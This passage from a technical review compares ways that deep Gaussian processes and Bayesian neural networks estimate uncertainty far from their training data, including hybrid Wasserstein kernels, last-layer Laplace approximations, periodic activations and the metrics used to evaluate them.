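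The sizes of the error bars matter more in the paper's medical test, which uses data from an infant health programme to predict how much each child would benefit from treatment. The model passes its most uncertain cases to an expert and is scored on its error on the rest. Passing on 10% of cases at random left an error of 0.91, while passing on the 10% that DUE was least certain about left 0.48. In a harder version that shifts the mix of children and passes on half the cases, the error was 1.63 with random selection and 1.05 with DUE's. This is good evidence, from a realistic decision, that DUE's variance ranks errors.

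### Gaussian processes on several hidden layers

Constraining the network requires control over its training, which users of pretrained networks don't have. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Vecchia Gaussian Process Ensembles on Internal Representations of Deep Neural Networks*, leave the network unchanged and fit a separate GP to the output of each hidden layer. They cite evidence that feature collapse usually happens near the end of a network, so two inputs with the same features in the last layer should still differ in an earlier one.

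To handle large datasets, each GP conditions only on the training inputs nearest to the test input in its layer's feature space. The neighbours also help to interpret a prediction, since they are the training examples that the network treats as similar. If layer $k$ gives a variance $\sigma_k^2$, the combined variance is

$$\sigma^2 = \Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\sigma_k^{-2}\Big)^{-1}, \qquad \sum_k \beta_k = 1$$

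where the weights $\beta_k$ can depend on the input.

This formula gives layers with low variance a lot of influence. Suppose that at a far input, four of five layers have the full prior variance of 1, but the last has collapsed to a variance of 0.02. With equal weights, the combined variance is 0.09. To keep it above 0.5, the collapsed layer's weight must be below about 2%. The early layers' variances still indicate that the input is far away, but the final variance reflects this only if the weights sufficiently discount the collapsed layer. A simple average of the five variances would be 0.80, so a different way of combining the layers might work better for far inputs.

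Distances in the earliest layers are close to distances between raw inputs, so the NeurIPS objection to pixel distance also applies to them. Jimenez and Katzfuss developed the method for regression and suggest combining it with related work to extend it to classification.

### A kernel that compares uncertainties

In a deep GP, the next layer normally receives only a far input's sampled hidden value, not its high variance. Popescu and colleagues pass on the variance too, through a hybrid kernel that multiplies two parts. One is the usual squared exponential kernel on the sampled values $h$ and $h'$. The other depends on the Wasserstein-2 distance between the Gaussians they came from, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. In one dimension, for Gaussians with means $m, m'$ and standard deviations $s, s'$,

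$$W_2^2 = (m-m')^2 + (s-s')^2$$

With the lengthscale convention of the single GP, the hybrid kernel is

$$k = s_2^2\exp\left(-\frac{(h-h')^2 + (m-m')^2 + (s-s')^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The kernel is an ordinary squared exponential on the triple $(h, m, s)$ of sampled value, mean and standard deviation. It works the same way as connecting the input to every layer, because the difference in standard deviations sets an upper bound on the covariance whatever the sampled values are. The inducing points in the hidden layers must also be Gaussians, each with a learned mean and variance.

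For example, suppose a training input has hidden distribution $\mathcal N(0, 0.1^2)$ and a far input has $\mathcal N(0, 1)$, and both happen to produce the sample $h = 0$. The next layer has one inducing point, with distribution $\mathcal N(0, 0.1^2)$ and sample 0, and a prior variance of 1. An ordinary kernel gives both inputs a non-parametric variance of 0. With the hybrid kernel, the training input still gets 0, but the far input's squared Wasserstein distance from the inducing point is $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and its non-parametric variance is $1-e^{-0.81/l^2}$:

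| Lengthscale $l$ | Training input | Far input, width 1 | Far input, width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The last column applies when all five hidden dimensions have the same gap in standard deviation, which adds up across dimensions. A long lengthscale weakens the signal, and nothing in training stops the lengthscale from growing.

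The kernel also helps with PCA mean functions. An input displaced along a discarded direction has the same mean function value as an ordinary input but a higher first-layer standard deviation, which the next layer can now detect. However, the kernel cannot rank very far inputs by distance, because they all have the same first-layer standard deviation.

The loss of hidden-layer uncertainty under a factorised posterior helps here, because it makes the standard deviation at training inputs very small and so widens the gap between training and far inputs. Posterior collapse removes this gap, since every hidden value then has the prior variance.

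Before training, all inputs have the same hidden distribution, so the Wasserstein part of the kernel equals 1 and the model is an ordinary deep GP. After training, the kernel depends on the fitted distribution of the layer below. The extra variance at far inputs therefore comes from this kernel design, and Bayesian inference in the original deep GP would not produce it.

### When the kernel gives far inputs a higher variance

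Proposition 4.1 of Popescu and colleagues compares the same two inputs as their earlier condition on the slope: a far input with first-layer mean 0 and variance $s_1^2$, and a familiar one with mean $M$ and variance $V$. It keeps the earlier assumptions, with the even spacing now applying to the inducing points' means, and adds that the inducing points have a variance $s_Z^2$ no larger than $s_1^2$. The far input then has the higher variance in the second layer if

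$$s_1^2 \gg s_Z^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad V \approx s_Z^2$$

The proof uses a single inducing point halfway between 0 and $M$. Both inputs are equally far from it in mean, so the comparison depends only on the standard deviations and reduces to $(s_1-s_Z)^2 \ge (\sqrt V - s_Z)^2$. This holds whenever $s_Z \le \tfrac12(s_1+\sqrt V)$, so the stated conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. For example, with $s_1 = 1$ and $\sqrt V = 0.1$, the inducing point's standard deviation can be as high as 0.55.

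The proof compares only the non-parametric variance. The total variance also depends on the learned function's slope at each input, which matters less when $V$ is small. Popescu and colleagues expect training to meet the conditions, because inducing points tend to end up among the training inputs' hidden values, with similar variances. They encourage this by initializing the inducing points with a low variance, and suggest global inducing points would guarantee the match.

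They also derive a sufficient condition for training inputs to merge as layers accumulate, and show that the hybrid kernel meets it less easily than an ordinary kernel. This is limited evidence that the hybrid kernel helps prevent merging, because inputs could still merge in a model that doesn't meet the condition.

### Results on images

Popescu and colleagues tested the kernel in convolutional deep GPs, which apply GPs to small patches of an image. They trained on MNIST digits and tried to detect images from three other datasets: letters in many typefaces (NotMNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST). The uncertainty score was the entropy of the non-parametric variance in the last layer. Each pair below gives the AUC with the ordinary kernel, then with the hybrid one:

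| Hidden layers | Inducing points | Letters | House numbers | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.71, 0.87 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.69, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 1.00 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.64, 0.97 | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.94, 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.59, 0.84 | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.92, 0.98 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.64, 0.95 | 0.97, 1.00 | 0.94, 0.96 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.70, 0.86 | 0.89, 1.00 | 0.84, 0.92 |

The hybrid kernel scored higher in 15 of the 18 comparisons and tied in the other three. Its advantage was largest on letters, where its average AUC was 0.91, compared with 0.66 for the ordinary kernel. House numbers and clothes look so unlike handwritten digits that even the ordinary kernel usually detects them.

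The hybrid kernel only partly avoids the drop in performance that comes with more inducing points. When the number of inducing points doubled, its AUC on letters fell from 0.97 to 0.84 with two hidden layers and from 0.95 to 0.86 with three. Popescu and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The choice of score also puts the ordinary deep GP at a disadvantage, because its non-parametric variance can vanish in hidden layers while its total variance stays higher for far inputs, as happened in the paper's toy regression problem. Comparing total variance would show how much the new kernel adds for someone who uses the whole prediction.

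Another of their experiments, which swelled the strokes of MNIST digits by increasing amounts, comes closer to testing whether variance rises with distance. With 50 inducing points, the two kernels behaved similarly. With 100, the non-parametric variance of ordinary models with two and four layers stopped responding to the swelling, while the hybrid models' variance kept rising steadily. When they rotated the digits instead, the two kernels showed much the same pattern.

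On ordinary test data, the hybrid kernel generally gave a better log-likelihood on regression datasets, except for two wine datasets, and roughly equal results on most classification datasets. Better detection therefore did not clearly worsen the fit.

Popescu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to labelling tissue types in brain scans. Their model came close to the accuracy of U-Net, a standard network for this task, and detected abnormal scans better than earlier Bayesian networks. *Distributional Deep Gaussian Processes* (Popescu, 2026), the most recent version, reports consistently better out-of-distribution detection with convolutional models and better performance on tabular data.

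## Bayesian neural networks far from the data

A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty comes from a posterior over its weights. It has no GP layer whose variance could return to a prior value far from the data. The effect of the posterior on predictions there depends heavily on the activation function, the non-linear function that each hidden unit applies. The most common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns an input $z$ into $\max(0,z)$. Far from its training data, an ordinary ReLU classifier with a single set of weights gives one class a probability close to 1. Using a posterior over the weights lowers that probability but may leave it high.

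### Why ReLU classifiers become certain

A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. With two classes whose logits differ by $g$, the confidence in the class with the higher logit is $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the softmax confidence of a ReLU network tends to 1 along almost any ray leaving the origin. The network divides the input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. A ray cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so it must eventually stay in one region. From there on, the logits at the point $\alpha x$ on the ray are $\alpha V x + a$ for a fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$, and the gap between the top two grows linearly with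 $\alpha$. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 0.993 after 10 units and 0.99995 after 20.

The theorem fails only in regions where two classes have identical rows in $V$, which Hein and colleagues consider hard to imagine in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant to improve calibration, does not help either, because dividing by 10 only means an input must be ten times as far away to get the same confidence.

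The result applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values are bounded. For images, Hein and colleagues therefore trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images and on the most confidently classified image near each noise image. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets.

They also proved that a classifier built from squared exponential bumps around the training inputs returns to equal class probabilities far from those inputs. Suppose there are ten classes, the bumps have lengthscale $l$, and the weights of any two classes differ by at most 10 in total. Their formula then gives every class a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is at least $3.05\,l$ from the nearest training input. The classifier has no posterior, so a return to equal probabilities doesn't require Bayesian inference.

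### A Gaussian posterior on the last layer

The Bayesian treatment that takes the least computation fixes the trained network up to its last hidden layer and puts a Gaussian distribution only on the final weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) analysed this approach for binary classification in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They obtain the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which is centred on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there.

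If the logit has mean $m$ and variance $v$, averaging the probability over the Gaussian gives approximately

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

Far along a ray, the last hidden layer's outputs grow linearly with distance, so the mean and the standard deviation of the logit do too. Suppose the mean is $2a$ and the standard deviation $a$, with $a$ proportional to distance. As $a$ grows, the 1 under the square root stops mattering and the confidence tends to

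$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/8}}\right) = \sigma(3.19) = 0.96$$

The exact average tends to 0.977, the probability that a draw from a Gaussian with its mean two standard deviations above zero is positive. The probability from an ordinary network would tend to 1. The approximate limit would be 0.83 if the mean equalled the standard deviation, and 0.69 if it were half the standard deviation.

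Kristiadi and colleagues' theorem bounds the limit for every direction at once. With $\mu$ the mean of the final weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest variance that the Gaussian gives any direction in weight space, the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

This is always below 1 but can be too close to 1 to be useful. With $\|\mu\| = 10$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, it is $\sigma(160)$, which rounds to 1 in double precision. A larger prior variance for the weights lowers the confidence far from the data, but also near it.

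A limit of 0.96 is a weaker guarantee than a return to 0.5. The confidence is practically the same at a hundred units as at a thousand, so it cannot rank far inputs by distance. Confidence on far inputs can also exceed confidence on difficult but familiar inputs, and then no threshold separates the two groups.

The last-layer method worked well in two-class experiments. Its average confidence on noise images multiplied by 100 was between 50.6% and 67.5%, compared with about 99% or more for ordinary networks. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly to make confidence on noise low, so these inputs resemble the ones used for tuning. The method doesn't change the predicted classes, but it lowered average confidence on ordinary test digits from 99.9% to 79.4%.

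With more classes, which the theorem does not cover, the results varied. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the confidence of the CIFAR-10 model fell to 17.4%, close to the 10% that equal probabilities would give. The MNIST model's confidence was still 99.9%, higher than on real digits, and its AUC for detecting the noise was 0.10, far worse than chance. A Laplace approximation over all the layers lowered the MNIST model's confidence to 55.6%, but gave 61.8% on CIFAR-10. Deep kernel learning with the same architectures gave confidences between 43% and 59% on the four noise datasets.

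### Variance that grows faster than the mean

The limit stays above 0.5 because the variance grows with the square of the distance, so the standard deviation grows at the same rate as the mean. Later in 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig added an independent GP whose variance grows with the cube of the distance (*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*).

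The added GP is itself a ReLU model. Place ReLU units along a line, so that the unit at position $c$ outputs $\max(0,x-c)$, and give each an independent random weight. An input at $x$ has passed only the units with $c<x$, and each contributes $(x-c)^2$ to the variance. With a finite number of units, the input eventually passes them all and the variance grows quadratically. With infinitely many, evenly spaced and suitably scaled, the variance is

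$$\sigma^2\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \tfrac13\sigma^2x^3$$

Kristiadi and colleagues add a mirror-image set of features for negative inputs and average over the input dimensions. The GP's variance is zero at the origin and tiny near it, so if the data are centred there, adding the GP barely changes predictions on familiar inputs. It can therefore be attached to an already trained network. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with $C$ classes, each class probability tends to $1/C$ far from the data.

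The return to equal probabilities can be slow. Here is the earlier example with and without an extra variance of $0.1a^3$:

| $a$ | Ordinary network | Gaussian last layer | With the added GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

The variance of a GP with a squared exponential kernel levels off far from the data, but this variance keeps increasing with distance, so it still distinguishes far inputs from even farther ones. However, the distance is measured from the origin, so the extra GP adds almost no variance in a gap between two clusters on either side of the origin.

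To increase the effect at moderate distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the GP to the network's hidden features. The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, averaged over five outside datasets, fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for the MNIST model, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for the CIFAR-10 model. Using noise images to tune the size of the added variance reduced the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2%, but slightly worsened the ECE on familiar images.

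A method can also limit confidence far from the data without a posterior over weights. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that, for ReLU classifiers, this class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. Hein and colleagues had argued that a reject option would not solve the overconfidence problem, so the design of the extra class matters.

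### Infinitely wide networks

An infinitely wide network is a GP, so its behaviour far from the data can be read from its kernel. In the recursion that Lee and colleagues use, $K^l(x,x)$ is the prior variance after $l$ hidden layers, and $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ are the variances of the weights and biases. With ReLU units,

$$K^l(x,x) = \sigma_b^2 + \tfrac12\sigma_w^2K^{l-1}(x,x), \qquad K^0(x,x) = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\frac{\|x\|^2}{d}$$

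where $d$ is the input dimension. The prior variance therefore grows with the squared length of the input at every depth. With a bounded activation such as tanh, whose output lies between $-1$ and $1$, it can never exceed $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2$.

Even if the prior variance keeps growing, the data can remove most of it. Without biases, a ReLU network's output at $\alpha x$ is exactly $\alpha$ times its output at $x$, so one noiseless observation at $x$ fixes the function along the whole ray through $x$. In other directions, the share of variance that remains depends on the angle between the observed input and the test input, not on their distance. The table shows this share after one noiseless observation, for one hidden layer without biases. In the last column, both inputs are so large that every tanh unit outputs practically $-1$ or $1$.

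| Angle between the test input and the observed input | ReLU | tanh, large inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 30° | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 60° | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 1 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 |

The tanh result is zero at 180° because a tanh network without biases computes an odd function, so its value at $x$ determines its value at $-x$. Adding biases weakens both patterns.

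Noise in the observation makes little difference on the ray. Suppose the prior variance at $x$ is 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the observed value is 1. The prediction has mean 9.9 and standard deviation 1.0 at $10x$, and mean 99 and standard deviation 10 at $100x$. The standard deviation rises with distance, but the mean stays about ten standard deviations from zero, so a classifier built on this function would remain certain. Bayesian inference here is exact and the network is infinitely wide, so the confidence comes from the model itself. The kernel's variance grows only quadratically, too slowly to prevent this, so Kristiadi and colleagues did not use it for their extension.

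### Activations with stationary kernels

A kernel is stationary if it depends only on the difference between two inputs, as the squared exponential does. Common activations give non-stationary kernels, and in two papers one group looked for activations that give stationary ones.

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, started from the Matérn family, a set of kernels for rougher functions that includes the squared exponential as its smoothest case. They derived activations that reproduce these kernels in an infinitely wide network, except for a factor that fades away from the origin. The prior variance at $x$ is proportional to

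$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x\|^2}{2\sigma_b^2+l^2}\right)$$

With $\sigma_b = l$, the variance is 5% of its central value three lengthscales from the origin and 0.02% five lengthscales away. The mean also goes to zero, so a classifier correctly returns to equal probabilities. But in regression the model would predict a value near 0 with an error bar near 0, whereas the variance of a GP with a stationary kernel returns to its prior value far from the data. Widening the distribution of the biases moves the problem farther from the origin but does not remove it.

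Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, solve this with activations that repeat forever. For one input dimension, let a hidden unit compute $\sqrt2\sin(wx+b)$, with $b$ uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Averaging the product of its outputs at $x$ and $x'$ over $b$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_b\big[2\sin(wx+b)\sin(wx'+b)\big] = \cos\big(w(x-x')\big)$$

which depends only on the difference. Averaging over a Gaussian $w$ with standard deviation $1/l$ gives the squared exponential kernel with lengthscale $l$. A Student-t distribution for $w$ gives a Matérn kernel. The infinitely wide network is then a GP with an ordinary stationary kernel, whose variance returns to the prior far from the data.

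At finite width, the match is imperfect. With $K$ hidden units drawn at random, the covariance between two distant inputs varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt K$, or 0.18 for 30 units. If the posterior covers only the output weights, the variance shrinks everywhere as data accumulate, as it does in SNGP. Including uncertainty about $w$ restores the variance far from the data. If the posterior standard deviation of $w$ is 0.1, the phase $wx+b$ is uncertain by about a radian ten units from the data, and much farther out the unit's output is practically random.

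Meronen and colleagues sampled the posterior of a network with 30 hidden units on the "banana" data. With periodic activations, the network was uncertain away from the data, much like its infinitely wide version. When trained on upright MNIST digits and tested on rotated ones, ReLU networks became overconfident, but networks with periodic activations, which had similar accuracy, did not. Networks with the earlier, locally stationary activations also avoided overconfidence, but rotated digits are not far enough from the training data to show their variance vanishing. A ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 had higher variance on CIFAR-100, whose images are similar, than on images of house numbers. The locally stationary network had small variance on every dataset.

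Periodic activations made approximate inference harder, though. The scalable methods often misjudged the uncertainty about the biases, so the networks needed many more hidden units than with accurate sampling.

Another approach trains a network's prior by adjusting the weight distribution and activations until the network's functions resemble those of a chosen GP. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that such training matches the GP only over the input range it uses. Outside that range, the network can be too confident or too uncertain. The paper's proposed remedy is again a trainable periodic activation.

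### Gaps between clusters of data

An input can lie between training points and still be many lengthscales from all of them. The usual approximations to the posterior over weights estimate uncertainty poorly at such inputs. One is factorised variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random hidden units at prediction time and uses the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty.

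Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved limits on the predictive variance of ReLU networks with one hidden layer under factorised Gaussian and dropout approximations. Let $p$ and $q$ be inputs on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. With a factorised Gaussian, the variance at any point between them that is closer to the origin than both cannot exceed the sum of the variances at $p$ and $q$. If the variance is 0.01 in a cluster of data at each of these inputs, it is at most 0.02 at the origin, whatever the prior variance. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance is a convex function of the input, so between $p$ and $q$ it cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those two points.

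This happens because the output weights are independent. For fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is the sum over hidden units of each unit's output-weight variance times its squared activation. Each term is convex, so the sum is too. Correlated weights add covariance terms that can be negative, and these can cancel the variance at both clusters while leaving it high in between.

Foong and colleagues compared the two approximations with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the infinitely wide GP on a problem with two clusters of data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the GP agreed closely and were much less certain in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters, while both approximations were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. The model is therefore uncertain in the gap, and the approximations lose that uncertainty.

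In principle, a second hidden layer removes the limit, because either approximation can then match any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired, given enough units. But training does not necessarily find such a solution, and Foong and colleagues observed similar overconfidence in deeper networks. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) had found that a much older method, a Laplace approximation applied to a linearised network, does far better in gaps. It also found that the standard test splits of the UCI datasets do not reveal the problem, since they rarely put test points in a gap.

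The prior variance can also be too large. Many users give every weight an independent standard Gaussian prior. Foong and colleagues calculate that a network with four hidden layers of 50 units then has a prior standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, while the targets normally have a standard deviation of 1. Even if the network's predictions returned exactly to this prior far from the data, the error bars would be too wide to be useful.

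### Wide factorised networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, proved that wide networks can fail in the opposite direction. For regression with Gaussian noise and an odd activation such as tanh ($\phi(-z) = -\phi(z)$), the predictions of the best factorised posterior converge to those of the prior as the width $M$ grows, at any depth and for any fixed dataset. The exact posterior instead converges to the posterior of the matching GP, which fits the data.

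A rough version of the argument for one hidden layer starts from the network's mean output. The output sums over the hidden units and divides by $\sqrt M$. Under the prior, an odd unit's average output is zero, so moving the mean prediction requires a shift $m_i$ in a unit's output weight and also a shift $u_i$ in its incoming weights. The mean is then about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i m_iu_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt M}\sum_i\tfrac12\big(m_i^2+u_i^2\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\sqrt M}$$

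because the KL divergence from the prior includes half of every squared shift. At an input of typical size, the bound of Coker and colleagues implies that moving the mean by 1 requires a KL divergence of at least 11 with 100 units and 106 with 10,000. Training will not accept an unlimited KL divergence, since beyond some point the prior itself would achieve a better objective. That point depends on the data but not on the width, so a wide enough network gives up on fitting.

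With ReLU units, the average output under the prior is positive, so shifting the output weights alone is enough to move the mean. Moving it by 1 at the same input takes a KL divergence of about 1.6 at any width. Coker and colleagues give a counterexample showing that their theorem fails for ReLU, but they also give a case in which a ReLU network underfits.

The theoretical bounds are too loose to apply at common widths, but the effect appeared in experiments by Coker and colleagues. With two observations, at $-1$ and $+1$, networks with more than 1,000 units predicted a mean within about 0.01 of the prior mean. On small regression datasets, the test error rose with width. Such a network's variance is the prior variance, which for tanh barely changes with distance once the input is large. The network resembles a deep GP after posterior collapse because its uncertainty is high but carries no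 information about where the data were. Practitioners often reduce the weight of the KL term, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this works partly because it counteracts the excessive pull toward the prior.

### When the posterior is accurate

Better inference would repair the gap and width failures. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, note that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on full datasets now provides reference posteriors, and that approximations that need less computation often differ from them substantially. Two studies from 2021 suggest that even an accurate posterior may perform poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

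Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) concluded that Bayesian neural networks are not intrinsically good at detecting outliers. They avoided approximation error by using infinitely wide networks, where inference is exact. The kernels of common architectures gave uncertainties that did not reflect where the training data lay, and finite networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave consistent results. In the ReLU table above, for example, the prediction is certain at a training input multiplied by 100, because scaling does not change the input's angle.

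Meronen and colleagues partly answer this objection with periodic activations, which change the kernel to one under which predictive variance grows with distance from the data, and leave the inference unchanged. This is consistent with the diagnosis by Henning and colleagues that the fault lies in the prior over functions that standard networks imply. Users then have to choose a prior for its uncertainty as well as its accuracy, and a kernel that treats images as points in pixel space may generalise poorly.

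*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studies accuracy when the inputs change but the correct answers do not, such as when noise corrupts a test image. Networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did worse on such images than a single ordinary network. This happens because some input directions never vary in training. For example, the corner pixels of MNIST digits are always black, so the data don't constrain the weights attached to them, and the posterior for those weights is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero.

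Suppose a corruption raises 100 such pixels to 1, and each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.5. Every hidden unit's input then gains a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. A ReLU unit whose input would have been $-1$, giving an output of 0, now outputs 1.5 on average over the posterior. The disturbance doesn't average out, so it can change the prediction as well as make it more uncertain.

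Izmailov and colleagues propose a first-layer prior whose covariance follows that of the data, which gives the weights on constant pixels almost no variance. This prior improved robustness to many corruptions, but it seems to have a drawback for recognising far inputs. The weights that spoil the average prediction also make the networks' predictions differ when a normally black pixel lights up. With the new prior, a change confined to those pixels has almost no effect on the output or its variance, much like a displacement that a PCA mean function discards. Whether that is desirable depends on whether the change is harmless noise or a sign that the input comes from outside the training distribution.

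### Outlier detection from small training sets

Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found a practical advantage for Bayesian networks when data are scarce. They trained factorised variational networks and ordinary ones on the same images, and scored unfamiliarity by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Each AUC below is an average over four outside datasets:

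| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUC, ordinary | AUC, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| MNIST, 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 | 86.1% | 88.0% | 0.90 | 0.91 |

With few MNIST images, the Bayesian networks were also much better classifiers, which may explain part of their lead in detection. Accuracy doesn't explain all of it, because with 5,000 images the accuracies were nearly equal and the AUC gap was still 0.16. On CIFAR-10, both networks started from weights trained on a much larger image dataset, and the Bayesian advantage almost disappeared.

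This is weak evidence against Henning and colleagues, because the posteriors were far from exact. The MNIST networks used factorised Gaussians and only a tenth of the usual KL penalty. The test also measures whether the networks are less certain about letters or clothes than about digits, not whether their uncertainty rises with distance from the training data.

A second score in the same experiments measures only the disagreement between networks sampled from the posterior, the part of the uncertainty that should grow away from the data. On MNIST with 1,000 images, its average AUC was 0.90, nearly as good as the entropy. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.69, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary network's entropy. Raina and Schmah attribute the poor CIFAR-10 result to the simple Gaussian prior they used there instead of the mixture of two Gaussians they used for MNIST. They did not test the two priors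 on the same dataset, so the difference could also come from the pretraining or the images.

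## Tests against shallow Gaussian processes and deep ensembles

Researchers use four main kinds of test to compare deep GPs with simpler models. One is one-dimensional extrapolation, in which they fit a curve and plot the error bars beyond the ends of the data to see whether the variance rises and where it levels off. But some failures don't appear with a single input dimension, such as when a PCA mean function discards a direction.

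Researchers can also hold out a region of a real dataset and record the variance and the error at each distance from the training inputs. This can show whether the variance rises with distance and, because the dataset supplies the correct outputs, whether its size matches the errors. The held-out inputs are seldom many lengthscales from the training inputs, though, because they come from the same dataset.

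Outlier detection tests whether a model trained on one dataset is more uncertain on another. It is a poor test of whether the error bars are the right size, since a digit classifier, for example, has no correct answer to give for a letter.

Corrupted-input tests add noise to the inputs or delete features while keeping the correct outputs. They show whether the error bars widen as the errors grow. But heavier corruption does not always move an input farther from the training data.

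### What the scores reward

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability density that a model gave to the correct output, averaged over the test points. Suppose a Gaussian prediction has the right mean, but its standard deviation is $k$ times the right size. The average log-likelihood then falls by

$$\log k + \tfrac12\left(\frac{1}{k^2}-1\right)$$

For Gaussian data and a Gaussian prediction with the correct mean, the expected negative log predictive density rises by 0.32 nats if the error bars are twice the right width, 0.81 if they are half of it and 47 if they are a tenth of it. A few overconfident predictions far from the data can therefore dominate the average. The score also depends on how accurate the means are, so a model with small errors and poor error bars can beat a better calibrated one.

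For regression, van der Lende and colleagues compute the ECE by comparing each confidence level with the share of outputs that fall inside its prediction interval, then averaging the gaps. If all the error bars are $k$ times the right size, the ECE is $\left|\tfrac12-\tfrac2\pi\arctan k\right|$, which is 0.20 for bars half the right width.

ECE can hide errors that cancel out. If half the test points have error bars twice too wide and the other half have bars twice too narrow, the ECE is only about 0.05, even though every error bar is wrong by a factor of two. The log-likelihood, by contrast, falls by 0.56. A model that is too cautious near the data and too confident far away could therefore look well calibrated by ECE.

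AUC depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so multiplying every variance by 100 leaves it unchanged. The order itself depends on which uncertainty the researcher chooses. For a classifier, the usual choice is the entropy of the average prediction, but Gillis and Trappenberg warn that it is high both for ambiguous inputs and for unfamiliar ones. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual members or posterior samples, which leaves a measure of their disagreement. Here are four pairs of predictions for a problem with two classes:

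| Probability of class A from each member | Entropy of the average, in bits | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1 | 0.92 |

Mutual information distinguishes the four cases, while entropy does not, but mutual information barely reflects the disagreement in the second row, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg also describe.

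The choice of score can reverse a comparison between models. Raina and Schmah trained an ordinary and a Bayesian network on 500 MNIST digits and tested whether they could detect Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. When the score was the highest logit, the AUC was 0.06 for the ordinary network and 0.999 for the Bayesian one. When it was the distance to nearby training points in logit space, the AUC was 0.99 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the Bayesian one.

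Deep GPs raise a similar problem. A score based only on the non-parametric variance, as in the MNIST outlier tests of Popescu and colleagues, puts an ordinary deep GP at a disadvantage.

### Variance and error in a held-out region

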